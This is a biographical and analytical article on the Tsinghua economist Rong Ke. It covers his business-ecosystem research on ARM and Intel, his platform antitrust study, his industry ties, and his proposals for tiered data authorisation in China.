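# Rong Ke (戎珂), Tsinghua University economist of the digital economy

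## Education and early career in Britain, 2003–2016

Rong Ke (戎珂) is an economist who studies the digital economy and directs the Institute of Economics in Tsinghua University's School of Social Sciences, in Beijing. Rong is his family name. Chinese sources put it first, while his English-language papers use the Western order, Ke Rong, which can be confused with the name of Ke Rongzhu, an economist at Zhejiang University whose family name is Ke. Rong came to economics from engineering through the practical question of how a company can sell a new technology when the firms that should build it into products have not yet started working together. He worked on that question in Britain for most of a decade before turning to platforms, data and artificial intelligence.

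### Training and posts

Most of the dates come from two Tsinghua University staff pages, *Rong Ke* in English and *戎珂* in Chinese, which agree about these years. Rong studied for a bachelor's degree in automation, the engineering of control systems, at Tsinghua from 2003 to 2007. He went straight to Cambridge for a PhD in manufacturing and management, at the Institute for Manufacturing and Downing College, and finished in July 2011. The publisher's author note for Rong and Shi's book *Business Ecosystems* dates the PhD to 2012, probably because he formally received the degree some months after finishing the work.

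Yongjiang Shi, who wrote that book with Rong, was his main co-author in these years. Shi was a lecturer at the Institute for Manufacturing and research director of its Centre for International Manufacturing, and had studied for more than twenty years how companies spread their factories and suppliers across countries. Shi co-wrote nine of the thirteen English-language journal articles that Tsinghua University lists for Rong between 2009 and 2016.

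Bournemouth University's business school hired Rong as a lecturer in strategy in 2011. According to a 2022 Tsinghua University profile, *Rong Ke, a “Shrimp” Growing up with His Motherland*, his first class there was in research methods, with more than 300 students from different countries. The profile describes him in Bournemouth as a new teacher who walked the Jurassic coast at weekends and had no projects and nothing to show for his work. A blog post that Rong wrote at the time is more cheerful, though the two accounts may describe different months. A small grant from the university had paid for a ten-month project with Shi, who brought the methods of operations management while Rong brought those of strategy. Two journal papers had been published and two more had been submitted. In August 2012 the pair also ran a seminar at the Academy of Management's conference in Boston on *shanzhai*,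 the Chinese trade in cheap phones made by small workshops, which more than twenty scholars attended.

Bournemouth promoted Rong to senior lecturer in 2014, and he spent 2014–2015 as a visitor at Harvard Business School. A 2015 journal article lists both Harvard and Bournemouth as his affiliations, which corroborates the visit. Only Tsinghua's pages record his year as senior lecturer at the University of Exeter's business school, in 2015–2016. According to Tsinghua's Chinese page, both British appointments were permanent, so he gave up a secure job when he returned to Tsinghua in 2016.

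### From supply chain to business ecosystem

The American strategy writer James Moore introduced the idea of the business ecosystem in a 1993 *Harvard Business Review* article. He meant a community of firms, customers, regulators and other parties whose products and strategies develop together. This joint development is called co-evolution, a term from biology, where two species co-evolve when each keeps changing in response to the other.

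A supply chain is narrower than a business ecosystem. It runs in sequence from the makers of parts to the final customer, and researchers mostly study how to deliver a known product cheaply and on time. Rong, Hu and colleagues (2015) argue in *Understanding business ecosystem using a 6C framework in Internet-of-Things-based sectors* that this leaves out the harder case of a new industry, where nobody has settled what the product is, who will want it or which firms will make it. There is no chain to manage yet, and supply-chain theory explains little about how one forms.

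Rong, Lin and colleagues (2018) argue in *Business ecosystem research agenda* that supply chains grow out of business ecosystems. Any established business has a pool of loosely connected parties around it, including other firms, trade associations and government bodies. A leading firm offers some of them a vision of a future product, and those who accept it form a new value chain. If the business succeeds, its members and their contacts enlarge the pool for the next venture. A firm that plans only for its direct suppliers and customers therefore ignores most of the parties that will determine whether its product gets made.

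In a 1996 book, Moore also described four stages in the life cycle of an ecosystem. At birth, firms look for an opening and develop a first way of serving customers. During expansion, they take the idea to a broad market. In the authority stage, the main components and processes are stable, and leading firms set the direction for everyone else. In the renewal stage, new ideas start a new ecosystem out of the mature one, though presumably this can fail.

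Moore had not worked out in detail what a company should do at each stage of an ecosystem's life, and Rong and Shi set out to fill that gap. They use "nurturing" to mean the deliberate steps by which a firm creates partners or aligns existing ones around its technology. In *Business Ecosystem Nurturing Process*, a chapter of their book, Rong and Shi (2015) use five phases instead of Moore's four and ask which of eight "constructive elements" of an ecosystem matter most to a firm in each phase.

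Rong and colleagues' clearest case of nurturing is ARM's entry into China in 2001. ARM, a British company, designs the basic architecture of microchips and licenses it to other firms, which design and sell the actual chips. When it arrived, China had no market for end products built on its designs and no engineers who knew the technology. Standard theories of international business advise a firm in that position to stay at home or expand abroad gradually through existing contacts. *Nurturing business ecosystems for growth in a foreign market* (Rong, Wu and colleagues, 2015) divides ARM's approach into three stages: incubating complementary partners, identifying the leading ones, and integrating the whole group. They picked ARM because it had succeeded, so the case shows that the approach can work but not how many other companies tried it and failed.

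### The 6C framework

Rong, Hu and colleagues developed the other main tool of the period, a checklist for describing any ecosystem. Their paper was about the Internet of Things, the linking of everyday objects to networks. One of its examples is the taxi app, which finds the nearest free cab and handles the payment. Such a service needs drivers, passengers, payment firms and, because it raises privacy questions, the government. They adapted a framework that earlier researchers had used for supply networks, which had context, configuration and capability as its three headings. They judged it not detailed enough for something as complex as an ecosystem and expanded it to six headings.

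| Element | What it covers in an ecosystem | Relation to the older three headings |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The life-cycle stage, and the missions, drivers and barriers that go with it | Kept, with the life-cycle stage added |
| Cooperation | How partners coordinate, and how they govern themselves | Split off from configuration |
| Construct | The basic structure and the infrastructure that supports it | Split off from configuration |
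| Configuration | The pattern of relationships among partners | Kept in a narrower sense |
| Capability | Communication and access, integration, learning, adaptation | Kept, in place of a list of supply functions such as production and logistics |
| Change | The shift from one pattern to another as a life cycle ends | New |

Most of the additions concern time and relationships. A supply network can be drawn as a map of firms and the deliveries between them. The cooperation heading covers why those firms work together, and the change heading covers what causes the network to change. Rong, Hu and colleagues used the six headings to sort the data from their case companies and found three patterns of Internet-of-Things ecosystem. Like a good interview guide, the headings help different researchers collect comparable facts, but they don't by themselves predict which arrangement of partners will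 succeed.

### ARM, Intel and the mobile computer

Much of the evidence for this comes from one industry around 2010, when the phone and personal-computer businesses were converging and it was unclear what the resulting device would look like. It had to connect to the internet as easily as a PC and run as long on a battery as a phone. Two papers from 2013 study how chip companies handled this convergence.

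Rong, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Linking business ecosystem lifecycle with platform strategy*, compared ARM, Intel and MTK (MediaTek, which sold complete single-chip solutions to phone makers). They studied nine sub-cases, three projects from each company, and interviewed people ranging from product managers to chief executives at the three firms and their partners. They report 77 interviews in 40 organisations, totalling 208 hours, and checked what they heard against documents and websites. The list of interviewees covers only about 35 distinct organisations, because five firms appear under more than one of the three companies (Tencent under all three), with the same number of interviewees each time.

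"Platform" in these papers means a shared technology, such as a chip design, on which other firms build their own products. Rong's later work uses the word mostly for businesses that connect groups of users, such as drivers and passengers. ARM's platform nearly failed because no one was building on it. The company was small, and its natural customer, the chip designer Texas Instruments, would not take its designs. So ARM went to Nokia, which bought chips from Texas Instruments. Nokia wanted its next phones to be small, energy-efficient and easy to upgrade, which ARM's architecture made possible, and it agreed to develop a phone on the ARM7 design. Nokia then suggested that Texas Instruments adopt ARM's technology too, which it did.

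ARM began to do deliberately what had first saved it by luck. It sorted its partners into three groups (chip makers, design support, and software, training and industry consortia) and gave each a different kind of help. In each market it wanted to enter, it also picked a leading chip designer and assigned its marketing, architecture, design and modelling teams to work with that firm on the next product. Feedback from these partners persuaded ARM that one high-end design would not suit everybody, so it split its range into designs for mobile computing, industrial control and simple embedded devices.

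Intel came to phones from the PC market, which it had won partly by offering PCI, a free standard that let other firms' components work with its processors, while IBM was charging for access to its own standard. Intel's XScale phone chip used ARM's architecture, as did the chips of Qualcomm and Texas Instruments, which already had partners in the mobile business. Intel had few partners there, especially in software, and it sold XScale. For its next attempt, a low-power chip called Atom, Intel set out to recruit partners first. It promoted the netbook, a stripped-down laptop, so that Atom would have sales and a group of manufacturers before it entered the phone market. Intel also backed Moblin, an open-source software project, and proposed a new class of product, the mobile internet device, for partners to develop, but it never opened the design of the chip itself.

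The second paper puts a general shape on such stories. Rong, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Nurturing business ecosystems to deal with industry uncertainties*, studied two groups of companies, one from the PC ecosystem and one from the mobile ecosystem. They found uncertainty of three sorts, about the technology, about its applications and about the market. Core firms answered it by offering a platform, and niche firms by supplying what the platform lacked, with an integrated supply chain behind them. Together the firms moved through three steps, which the authors call adjustment, adoption and convergence. The paper on ARM and Intel does not use those terms, but its cases give a fair idea of what they could mean in practice:

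- **Adjustment:** firms change their own plans to suit the unsettled industry. ARM turned from Texas Instruments to Nokia, and Intel designed for low power and opened up its software.
- **Adoption:** others commit to the technology, as Texas Instruments did with ARM's designs and as netbook makers did with Atom.
- **Convergence:** partners from the PC side and the phone side end up working on the same devices, and a new industry forms where two older ones met.

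The steps describe collective behaviour. They differ from ordinary strategy advice mainly in that no single firm can carry out the third one, however good its chip.

Rong, Lin and colleagues also graded each of their nine projects as closed, partly open or open in its technology, applications and organisation. They concluded that an open platform, like ARM's, suits the birth and expansion of an ecosystem; a dominating one, like Intel's, suits the authority phase; and an "opportunistic" one, like MTK's, suits renewal. MTK's cheap single chip let thousands of small Chinese manufacturers make phones, and by 2008 MTK chips were in a fifth of the phones shipped.

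There are reasons to doubt that rule. No company in the study went through every strategy in the sequence, so the life cycle is a composite of three firms with very different positions and habits. The study also based each firm's typical strategy on its successful projects, which makes it hard to say whether openness caused the success or only accompanied it. Intel's dominating strategy worked in PCs, and the paper gives no figures for the results of the Atom campaign.

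Rong, Lin and colleagues note that their three main cases came from a single industry and that others should test the pattern elsewhere. Rong, Shi and Yu say that they interviewed only industrial practitioners in mobile computing. The lack of other stakeholders is especially awkward for this theory, because regulators and associations are supposed to distinguish an ecosystem from a supply chain. Even the larger set of 77 interviews includes only one person from a government, in Shenzhen.

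### The book, and the trouble with the word

Rong and Shi's *Business Ecosystems*, published by Palgrave Macmillan at the end of 2014, has a chapter each on ARM, Intel and MTK. The remaining chapters generalise from these cases to the life cycle of ecosystems, their constructive elements, the patterns in which these combine, and the nurturing process. In an endorsement that Bournemouth University published with its announcement, Moore called the book "a landmark in the field of business strategy" and praised Rong's access to top leaders in three related global ecosystems. He wrote that ecosystems are hard to study from outside because their members usually keep their plans secret. The praise is fairly specific, but the book extends Moore's own concept and he later wrote papers with Rong, so it is better evidence of Rong's standing among ecosystem researchers than of whether the theory is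 right.

People outside that circle complain that "ecosystem" is a loose metaphor. A forest has no leader and no shared vision. In biology, co-evolution also occurs between predators and their prey, whereas the business version usually assumes that everyone gains. And if suppliers, customers, competitors, universities and governments all belong, it is hard to name anyone who doesn't, which leaves little that could prove the concept wrong.

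Rong, Lin and colleagues answered in their 2018 review that the theory now stretches "far beyond an ecological metaphor". They point out that it has roots in systems theory as well as biology, and has picked up working concepts from research on networks and platforms. The best support for this is the effort to make co-evolution observable. *The nature of the co-evolutionary process*, Liu and Rong's 2015 study of mobile-computing firms in Greater China, Britain and the United States, divides it into three kinds of activity that a researcher can look for in a company: partners form a vision together, design together and create together.

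The reply is only half convincing, though. Another review that Rong, Lin and colleagues cite, from 2017, was written to reach a consensus definition, almost a quarter of a century after Moore's article. The strategy scholar Ron Adner had meanwhile taken a narrower approach, looking at the links between a central firm, its customers and the makers of complementary products. Rong and his co-authors think this reduces an ecosystem to a chain or a platform and misses how it changes. They have a point, but claims about this narrower set of links are much easier to test.

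The ARM case offers evidence both for and against needing the concept of an ecosystem. ARM, Texas Instruments and Nokia formed a simple supply chain, and in the paper's own words, ARM "leveraged the supply chain players". A supply-chain specialist could describe that relationship without the word ecosystem, but would struggle to explain the period before the chain existed, when ARM had a design that no one had adopted and had to work out whom to persuade first.

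## Return to Tsinghua and research on platforms, from 2016

Rong returned to Tsinghua in 2016 as a tenure-track associate professor. According to the university's staff pages, the only source for his promotions there, he won tenure and became deputy director of the Institute of Economics in 2018, and became a full professor and deputy dean of the university's Institute for Global Industry in 2021.

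A 2022 profile from Tsinghua University gives Rong's reasons for leaving Britain. On his walks along the coast, he wondered why he was living "like a retiree" in his early thirties. The inventiveness of the companies he had seen in Shenzhen also impressed him so much that he wanted to tie his future to China's. He compared the choice to adding vectors, since the same effort takes a researcher further if it points in the right direction. The university published the profile six years after the move, in the tenth-anniversary year of its School of Social Sciences, and the anniversary probably explains some of the patriotic tone. But the move also made practical sense, because Rong studied how new industries form and China had many of them.

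### From factories to platforms

His research subject changed over several years, according to Tsinghua University's list of his publications. Up to 2018, many of his papers were about manufacturing, including electric vehicles, wind turbines and 3D printing. In 2016 he wrote with two colleagues about how the ride-hailing companies Didi and Uber had won legal status in China. He later published papers on online games, video sites, shared bicycles and the short-video apps Douyin and Kuaishou.

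His earlier question applied fairly well to platforms. ARM had to work out which company to persuade first, and a ride-hailing app has the same problem with drivers and passengers, since neither group will join without the other. Once both have joined, each new user makes the service more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. Growth can then lead to more growth and leave little room for a rival. A government therefore has to decide whether to intervene, a problem the chip papers had hardly covered.

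Rong worked with the economist Wang Yong on platform research. Their 2018 book *Platform Governance* (平台治理) covers the design, running and regulation of online markets. A 2017 article by Rong, Wang and Ma Xiaonan is about the sharing economy, in which people share or rent things through an app. Its title describes a crossroads between splitting costs and running a business. The difference matters to regulators because somebody who drives strangers around all day arguably needs a taxi licence, while a commuter who offers a spare seat for petrol money hardly does.

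Two of his doctoral students joined this work. Zhou Di started in 2017 and is now an associate professor at Tongji University, and Kang Zhengyao started in 2018 and now teaches at the University of Bristol. Rong's earlier studies of ARM and Intel relied on interviews, but a 2022 paper with Zhou and others used an online experiment to test the effect of a shopping platform showing people which friends they have in common.

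### Chinese companies abroad

Ronaldo Parente, who teaches business at Florida International University, became Rong's main collaborator on research into companies that expand abroad. In *Adapting and sustaining operations in weak institutional environments*, Parente, Rong and colleagues (2019) studied how a multinational keeps operating in a country where conflict has weakened the state and the courts. They used qualitative evidence to follow one Chinese state-owned company over time in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

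They argue that the company survived by acting together with both governments, state-owned and private firms, and local communities. They divide the process into exploring, establishing and embedding, and find that these other parties took on new roles as the company settled in. The study uses the business ecosystem idea again, but includes evidence about governments and communities, which the earlier work on mobile computing mostly lacked.

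However, the case can't show how much the ecosystem mattered, because the Chinese government was both the company's owner and one of its partners. A private firm that built the same local relationships might still have failed without that backing, and Parente and colleagues had no such firm for comparison.

With Zhou and Parente, Rong then asked why platform companies struggle abroad. They used several methods, and their main explanation is "informal institutional distance", the gap between two countries in unwritten rules such as customs and habits of trust. This gap would hurt a platform more than a manufacturer, because a manufacturer can ship a finished product, while a platform has to get local strangers to deal with one another. The Academy of Management, the main international association of management scholars, published an early version in its 2020 proceedings. Tsinghua's English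 page lists that version as a best-paper finalist, while the newest Chinese page lists a best-paper award in international management for the same year.

### A second computing ecosystem

In June 2019 a Chinese digital-infrastructure company that had just lost its supply of foreign chips emailed Rong. Tsinghua University's 2022 profile of him does not name the company or the country that had cut it off. The company had its own advanced chips but lacked a chain of other firms to build on them. Rong then began helping Chinese infrastructure companies develop their own ecosystems and rely less on foreign technology and hardware.

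This is a harder problem than ARM faced in China, where the market barely existed. A company selling a replacement chip has to win over software makers and customers who already have something that works.

In 2021 Rong, Shi Xinwei and Zhou published an article in the Chinese journal *Studies in Science of Science* (科学学研究) on how to build a "second innovation ecosystem" for the computing industry. This ecosystem would presumably exist alongside the established, largely foreign ecosystem of chips and operating systems, giving companies an alternative if they lose access to the first.

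The idea makes sense as insurance, but it would be expensive because developers would have to write and maintain their software twice, and few would volunteer while imported chips are still on sale. ARM's success is only partial evidence that it can work. Nokia chose ARM's design on its technical merits, whereas the main attraction of a second ecosystem is that nobody abroad can cut off access to it. Customers may not pay for that protection until they lose access to the existing ecosystem, so a government or a very large company would probably have to cover the cost at first.

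### Platform antitrust and start-ups

In 2026 Rong, Zhou and Yi Jingtao published an economic explanation of the competitive advantage of platform companies' ecosystems in *中国社会科学* (Social Sciences in China). Rong, Sokol and colleagues had already described part of that advantage in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023). The firms that supply a platform with goods or services can usually work for its rivals too, but by investing in the best of them, the platform can keep them to itself and quickly gain power in their industries.

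Economists disagree about what this does to newcomers. A start-up may struggle to raise money when a giant backs its rival. But the hope of selling to a giant is one reason investors back start-ups.

On 7 February 2021 the Chinese government issued its Anti-Monopoly Guidelines for the Platform Economy, which restrict acquisitions, exclusive dealing, price discrimination and platforms favouring their own products. In April regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forcing merchants to sell only on its site. In October they fined Meituan, a delivery company, 3.4 billion yuan. Tencent cut its stake in the retailer JD.com from 17% to 2.3% that December, and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, closed its strategic investment department a month later.

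Rong and Zhou, with Daniel Sokol of the University of Southern California and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School, asked whether start-ups and investors moved into the space the giants had to leave. They used two Chinese business databases to count new firms and venture investments in 168 industries, from a year before the guidelines to a year after. They left out investments by the six big platforms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DiDi, Meituan and JD.com) because the policy was meant to reduce those. They compared the 41 industries where the platforms already had a strong presence, through their core business, a subsidiary or a large company they had backed, with the other 127.

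The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. It assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the policy, and attributes any difference between their changes to the policy. Rong, Sokol and colleagues give the final estimates in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. Relative to the comparison group, monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66% and the number of new firms by 17.37%.

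The raw averages in the 2023 version are worth a look, because they make "fell" more complicated.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 platform industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New firms, 41 platform industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New firms, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

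Investment in the platform industries fell only slightly, and the drop is not statistically significant. About four fifths of the gap comes from growth in the other industries. The number of new firms fell in both groups, although the text of the 2023 version says it rose in both.

If nervous investors moved money from e-commerce into one of the 127 other industries, the method would count the same money twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. The policy would then have redirected venture capital more than it reduced it. Rong and colleagues report that investors do not appear to have simply moved their capital abroad, but they could still have moved it within China.

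The "before" year ran from February 2020 to January 2021, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people stuck at home relied on delivery, games and online classes. Some of the later gap could therefore come from other industries recovering.

Rong and colleagues ran several checks for problems like these. The two groups followed similar paths in the months before the guidelines, which is some evidence against a pandemic effect. The gap remained when they compared the 41 industries with only the 41 most similar ones, when they dropped education, which a separate government policy affected in July 2021, and when they looked at just the six months on either side of the guidelines. They also picked industries at random 500 times and found almost no gap on average. This makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't rule out some other shock to the same 41 industries.

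The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2023 version estimates the gaps at 26.73% for investment and 18.72% for new firms, but an alternative count-data model in the same paper implies roughly 34% and 28%.

The guidelines were also not the surprise that the 2023 version describes. Regulators had published a draft on 10 November 2020, and the share prices of many large internet companies dropped sharply, according to *China’s SAMR signals enforcement focus on digital sector*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. *Platform Players Bracing for Tighter Antitrust Scrutiny in China*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes leading companies as having braced themselves over the previous twelve months. If investors had already pulled back by February, the study would understate the guidelines' effect, and if they had rushed to finish deals before the rules arrived,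 the study would overstate it. The monthly estimates show no clear sign of either.

Rong and his co-authors think uncertainty explains the result, because founders and investors could no longer tell which business models regulators would allow and so held back. In support, Rong and his colleagues found that the decline was concentrated in seed and early-round funding, and that new firms in the affected industries resembled the big platforms less than before. But investors might also have held back because the big platforms could no longer buy start-ups so easily. That would cause much the same drop in early funding but need a different remedy, since clearer rules would reassure uncertain investors without making it easier for the platforms to buy start-ups.

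The 2023 version of the study used investment and new firms as measures of competition and concluded that competition had weakened. The published paper, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, which *Management Science* accepted in 2025, claims only that entrepreneurship weakened. This is a better reading of the data, because a count of start-ups misses some gains in competition, such as merchants now being able to sell on two sites instead of one.

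An American study, *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023), found that weaker enforcement also discouraged investors. After federal antitrust field offices closed in 2013, venture capitalists invested less in the areas that had lost protection. The two results are compatible if investors like steady enforcement against abusive local firms and dislike a sudden change in the rules for a whole sector. Together, they make it hard to argue from the Chinese case that antitrust in general is bad for start-ups.

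Sean Heather, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calls the guidelines China's version of the European Union's Digital Markets Act and treats the study's result as evidence against such rules. Rong and his co-authors had warned in 2023 that their results were short-term and might reflect conditions particular to China, though they wrote in a later summary that the implications are not unique to China.

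### Ties to the companies he studies

According to an older Chinese staff page at Tsinghua University, Rong has given "theoretical and strategic support" to Huawei, China Electronics, ByteDance, Tencent and Haier on chips, digital ecosystems and data. The page also lists a consulting project for Huawei on ecosystem strategy. Tsinghua's English page on him lists Huawei, ByteDance, Haier, Tencent and China Mobile among the funders of his research. The newest page mentions projects for big technology companies but doesn't name them.

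Two of these companies, Tencent and ByteDance, are among the six platforms in the antitrust study, which questions the regulation of large platforms. When it was published, three of its four authors disclosed that they had done sponsored research or consulting in the previous three years for companies it mentions. Rong had worked for Tencent and for Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, Sokol for Meta, and Zhu for Meta, ByteDance and Microsoft.

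This doesn't make the numbers wrong. The counts come from commercial databases, and the data files are online, so others can rerun the analysis. The authors consulted experts from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance when drawing up an alternative list of affected industries, but that list produced slightly smaller effects than their own.

The ties could matter more for the choice of questions and the framing of the answers. The 2023 version advises platforms to regulate themselves to avoid giving competitors "easy targets" for harsher government rules. This advice takes the regulated companies' point of view, and a researcher who worked for merchants' associations might have given different advice and counted different things.

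Working with companies also has real benefits. The ecosystem research depended on managers who were willing to talk, and Rong used work on the gig economy with a short-video company in his teaching. Readers can allow for an interest when they know about it, as they do with the antitrust paper. A list on a staff page is less useful because it gives no dates or sums and doesn't link companies to particular papers.

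### The Journal of Digital Economy

Rong founded the *Journal of Digital Economy*, an English-language, open-access journal whose first volume appeared in 2022, and is its editor-in-chief. According to Tsinghua University, the database Scopus indexes it in its top tier, and it is rated B, probably on the Australian Business Deans Council's list, which runs from A* down to C. That is respectable for such a young journal. The China Information Economics Society also recognises it as its international journal, but Rong is the society's deputy secretary-general, so this is weaker evidence of what outsiders think of it.

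Many of Rong's collaborators help run the journal. The advisers listed on the publisher KeAi's *Editorial Board* page include Parente, James Moore and Peter Williamson, a Cambridge management scholar who has written with Rong and Kang. Five of the eight scientific editors, including Zhou and Kang, are Rong's former doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The editors of the subject departments come from a wider range of universities in China and Europe.

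New journals often publish people the founder knows at first, because established scholars have little reason to send good work to an unknown journal. The journal has also published Rong's own articles, including a research agenda for the digital economy in the first issue, a paper with Moore, and the study with Zhou and Parente of why platforms struggle abroad. Readers can be less sure of an article in a journal that its author edits than of one in *Management Science*, even if the reviewing was strict.

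## Data as a factor of production and policy advice, from 2020

In March 2020 the Chinese leadership declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Land and machines have owners and market prices, but it was unclear who owned data or what it was worth. Rong had already spent several years studying platforms, which depend on data, and he took up both questions. His main collaborator on them has been Liu Taoxiong, a fellow economist at Tsinghua's Institute of Economics.

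### Why data is hard to own

Economists call data non-rival because a thousand firms can use the same traffic records without using them up. This is a reason to share data widely, since one more user costs almost nothing. But buyers can copy and resell data, so a firm that paid to collect it has good reason to keep it to itself.

Li Sanxi, Li Jiaqi and Liu Xiaolu (2023), economists at Renmin University of China, describe other awkward features of data in *High-Quality Development of the Data Factor Market*. Data sets are more useful when combined, and using them can harm the privacy of people who are not party to the deal. For example, a passenger who lets an app share her pick-up points also reveals where her flatmate lives, without the flatmate's consent.

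Several parties also often create data together, so it has no obvious first owner. Who starts with the right to the data matters a lot, because bargaining with millions of app users is expensive. The economist Ronald Coase argued about property in general that if bargaining cost nothing, the starting owner would hardly matter, because they could sell the right to whoever valued it most.

### Tiered authorisation

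Rong and his co-authors propose tiered authorisation (分级授权), a scheme that grants permission to use data in levels. He and Liu wrote a 2022 paper on the mechanism with Zhou Di and Hao Fei, and a 2023 paper with Li Ruofei on data rights "based on the generating scenario". Rong presented tiered authorisation in an online lecture in January 2022, which drew 581,000 viewers according to Tsinghua University's *Lecture 2 of Frontiers of Digital Economy Lecture Series*.

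The scheme starts with the situation in which the data was generated, and those who generated it hold the first right to it. They choose what level of permission to give a platform. The platform can use the data up to that level, and so can pass on only what the permission covers.

The usual alternative is a long privacy policy that users must accept in full or give up the service. A cautious user who would refuse that policy might still agree to a limited request, so levels could increase the supply of data as well as protect privacy.

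Take one ride-hailing trip. The passenger types in an address, the driver's phone reports its location, and the platform matches the two and sets a fare. The result is a single record of a time, a route and a price, which all three helped to make. Suppose the app offers three levels of permission (invented here for illustration):

| Level | What the platform may do with the trip record | What it may pass on |
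|---|---|---|
| This trip only | Match, navigate, charge and settle complaints | What the driver and the payment firm need |
| Improve the service | Also train its own matching and pricing software | Nothing more |
| Share | Also combine the record with others for outside users | Records without names, for a stated purpose |

The platform asks the user to choose a sharing level before the trip and saves the choice with the trip record. If the city's traffic planners later want the data, the platform gives them only the trips marked for sharing. The planners can't then sell those records to an insurer, because the platform never had the right to sell them and so couldn't pass it on.

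Sharing is difficult when the driver agrees and the passenger doesn't. If the stricter choice governed the whole record, either person could block the other. The platform could instead split the record and share the driver's working hours without the passenger's address, but this wouldn't work for the route, which describes both people's movements.

### The December 2022 policy

In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy on basic data institutions, usually called the "Twenty Data Measures". It separates the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to run a business in data products, without naming a single owner. Zhang Xinbao (2023), a law professor at Renmin University, explains this structure in *Allocating Data Rights under the Structural Separation of Property Rights*.

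In the ride-hailing case, the platform might hold the trip records, a software firm might process them, and a third company might sell the resulting congestion map. A country could adopt both Rong's levels and the three rights, because the levels cover how much the passenger and driver allow and the rights cover what each company can do afterwards.

The policy also calls for "classified and graded" authorisation of public, company and personal data, which is close to Rong's vocabulary. Tsinghua University credits him with helping to draft national policy on basic data institutions, and the timing fits, since his lecture came eleven months before the policy. Writing in *Digital Government Construction* in August, Zhou (2022) had also recommended graded authorisation for data held by government departments. But the similar wording is by itself weak evidence of Rong's influence, because the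 drafters could have taken it from China's Data Security Law of 2021, which already required officials to classify and grade data for protection.

The policy is vaguer than Rong's scheme about who holds the first right. In *On the Rights and Duties of Data Sources and Data Processors* (2025), Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing quotes the policy's relevant article. Under that article, people and firms that data comes from can obtain or transfer a copy of data they helped to generate, and processors can control data they lawfully hold. Data can circulate with informed consent or on some other legal ground, so consent isn't always necessary.

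Chinese lawyers interpret this differently. Zhang would give the property interest in personal data to the processor who worked on it, and leave the individual with rights of personality, such as privacy. Shen would let the source hold, use and profit from original data, which is much closer to Rong's starting point.

Neither reading has settled the matter, because a policy document doesn't create legal rights by itself. Shen (2023) called turning the document's language into law an urgent challenge in *Data Property Rights*. In *The Legal Structure of Layered Data Rights*, Shi Jianzhong (2025) of China University of Political Science and Law still blamed unclear property rights for the weak data market. He writes that firms produce plenty of data, but little of it circulates because sharing is risky and the returns are low.

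### Is consent worth the trouble?

Asking for permission takes time. If ten million passengers a day each spent ten seconds choosing a level, that would total almost 28,000 hours daily. With a standing choice in the app's settings, each person would spend the ten seconds only once. But people forget what they agreed to, and a company may find a use for the data that nobody had in mind when they chose.

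Levels help here because they are standard. Xiong Bingwan and He Juan (2023) defend data rights on similar grounds in *Confirming Data Rights*. Old business partners can negotiate a detailed contract, but strangers need a right with familiar, fixed content so that the buyer doesn't have to investigate every data set from scratch. Clear rights would reduce the cost of trading if platforms used the same levels. If each app invents its own, a buyer of combined data has to work out what every label means.

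Joint creation is the harder problem. Ding Xiaodong (2023), also a law professor at Renmin University, argues in *Legal Reflections on the Fair Use of Data* that rights don't settle disputes over data, because data mixes many people's contributions and its meaning depends on where someone uses it. He would regulate conduct instead, for instance by letting individuals act as a group towards a company and giving merchants on a platform limited access to the platform's public data.

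Rong proposes settling data rights scenario by scenario rather than writing one rule for all data. This makes sense for a taxi ride, where everyone can see who took part. It helps much less, and Ding's objection seems strongest, once a company has combined a billion rides into a demand forecast, because each passenger's contribution to the forecast is close to nothing.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, however. A permission that covers navigation but not advertising is a rule about conduct. Xiong and He make the converse point that rules about conduct implicitly assign rights. If a regulator forbids a platform to sell trip records without the passenger's permission, it in effect gives the passenger a right.

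Permission also depends on people knowing what they are giving away. Wang Taiming, Li Sanxi and Liu Xiaolu (2024) modelled this in *Data Rights, Data Collection and Personalised Pricing*. They would let data collectors use and profit from data while users keep a right to delete it. Where the loss of privacy is large, or users underestimate it, they would ban collection. For tiered authorisation, this means some data, perhaps records of clinic visits, should not be available at any level.

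### Estimating China's data capital

In *Estimation of Data Capital and Its Contribution to China's Economic Growth* (2023), Liu, Rong and Zhang Yadi, an economist at Beijing Jiaotong University, treated data as capital, meaning a lasting asset that firms build up by spending on it, as they do with machinery. Data gains value as it is collected, cleaned, stored and processed. They valued it with a cost method, based on what it took to produce, and a value-added method, based on the value the work adds. They estimated the physical quantity of data separately, from the scale of storage.

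The new data capital of one year is called formation, and the accumulated total is the stock. Economists usually get from one to the other with a simple formula:

stock this year = (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year + formation this year

Depreciation matters because data ages. Last week's traffic is worth less to a driver than this morning's.

Liu, Rong and Zhang then compared provinces over time to estimate the output elasticity of data capital, the percentage by which output rises when data capital rises by 1%. Multiplying this elasticity by the growth rate of data capital gives data capital's contribution to economic growth. In a hypothetical example, if the elasticity were 0.05 and data capital grew by 20% a year, it would add one percentage point to growth, or a sixth of the total if the economy grew by 6%.

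They found that between 2003 and 2020 China's data capital grew much faster than GDP, both in total and per person. Its elasticity and its contribution to growth were clearly higher after 2011, and they call data capital an important driver of the Chinese economy.

These estimates depend on several assumptions. A cost method counts money wasted on useless data as value, and it assigns almost no value to data that users provide for free. The depreciation rate is also partly a guess, though it affects the size of the stock more than its growth. If data capital formation rises by 20% a year, doubling the depreciation rate from 15% to 30% eventually makes the estimated stock 30% smaller, but the stock still grows by 20% a year. The finding that data capital grew faster than GDP is therefore more reliable than any total in yuan.

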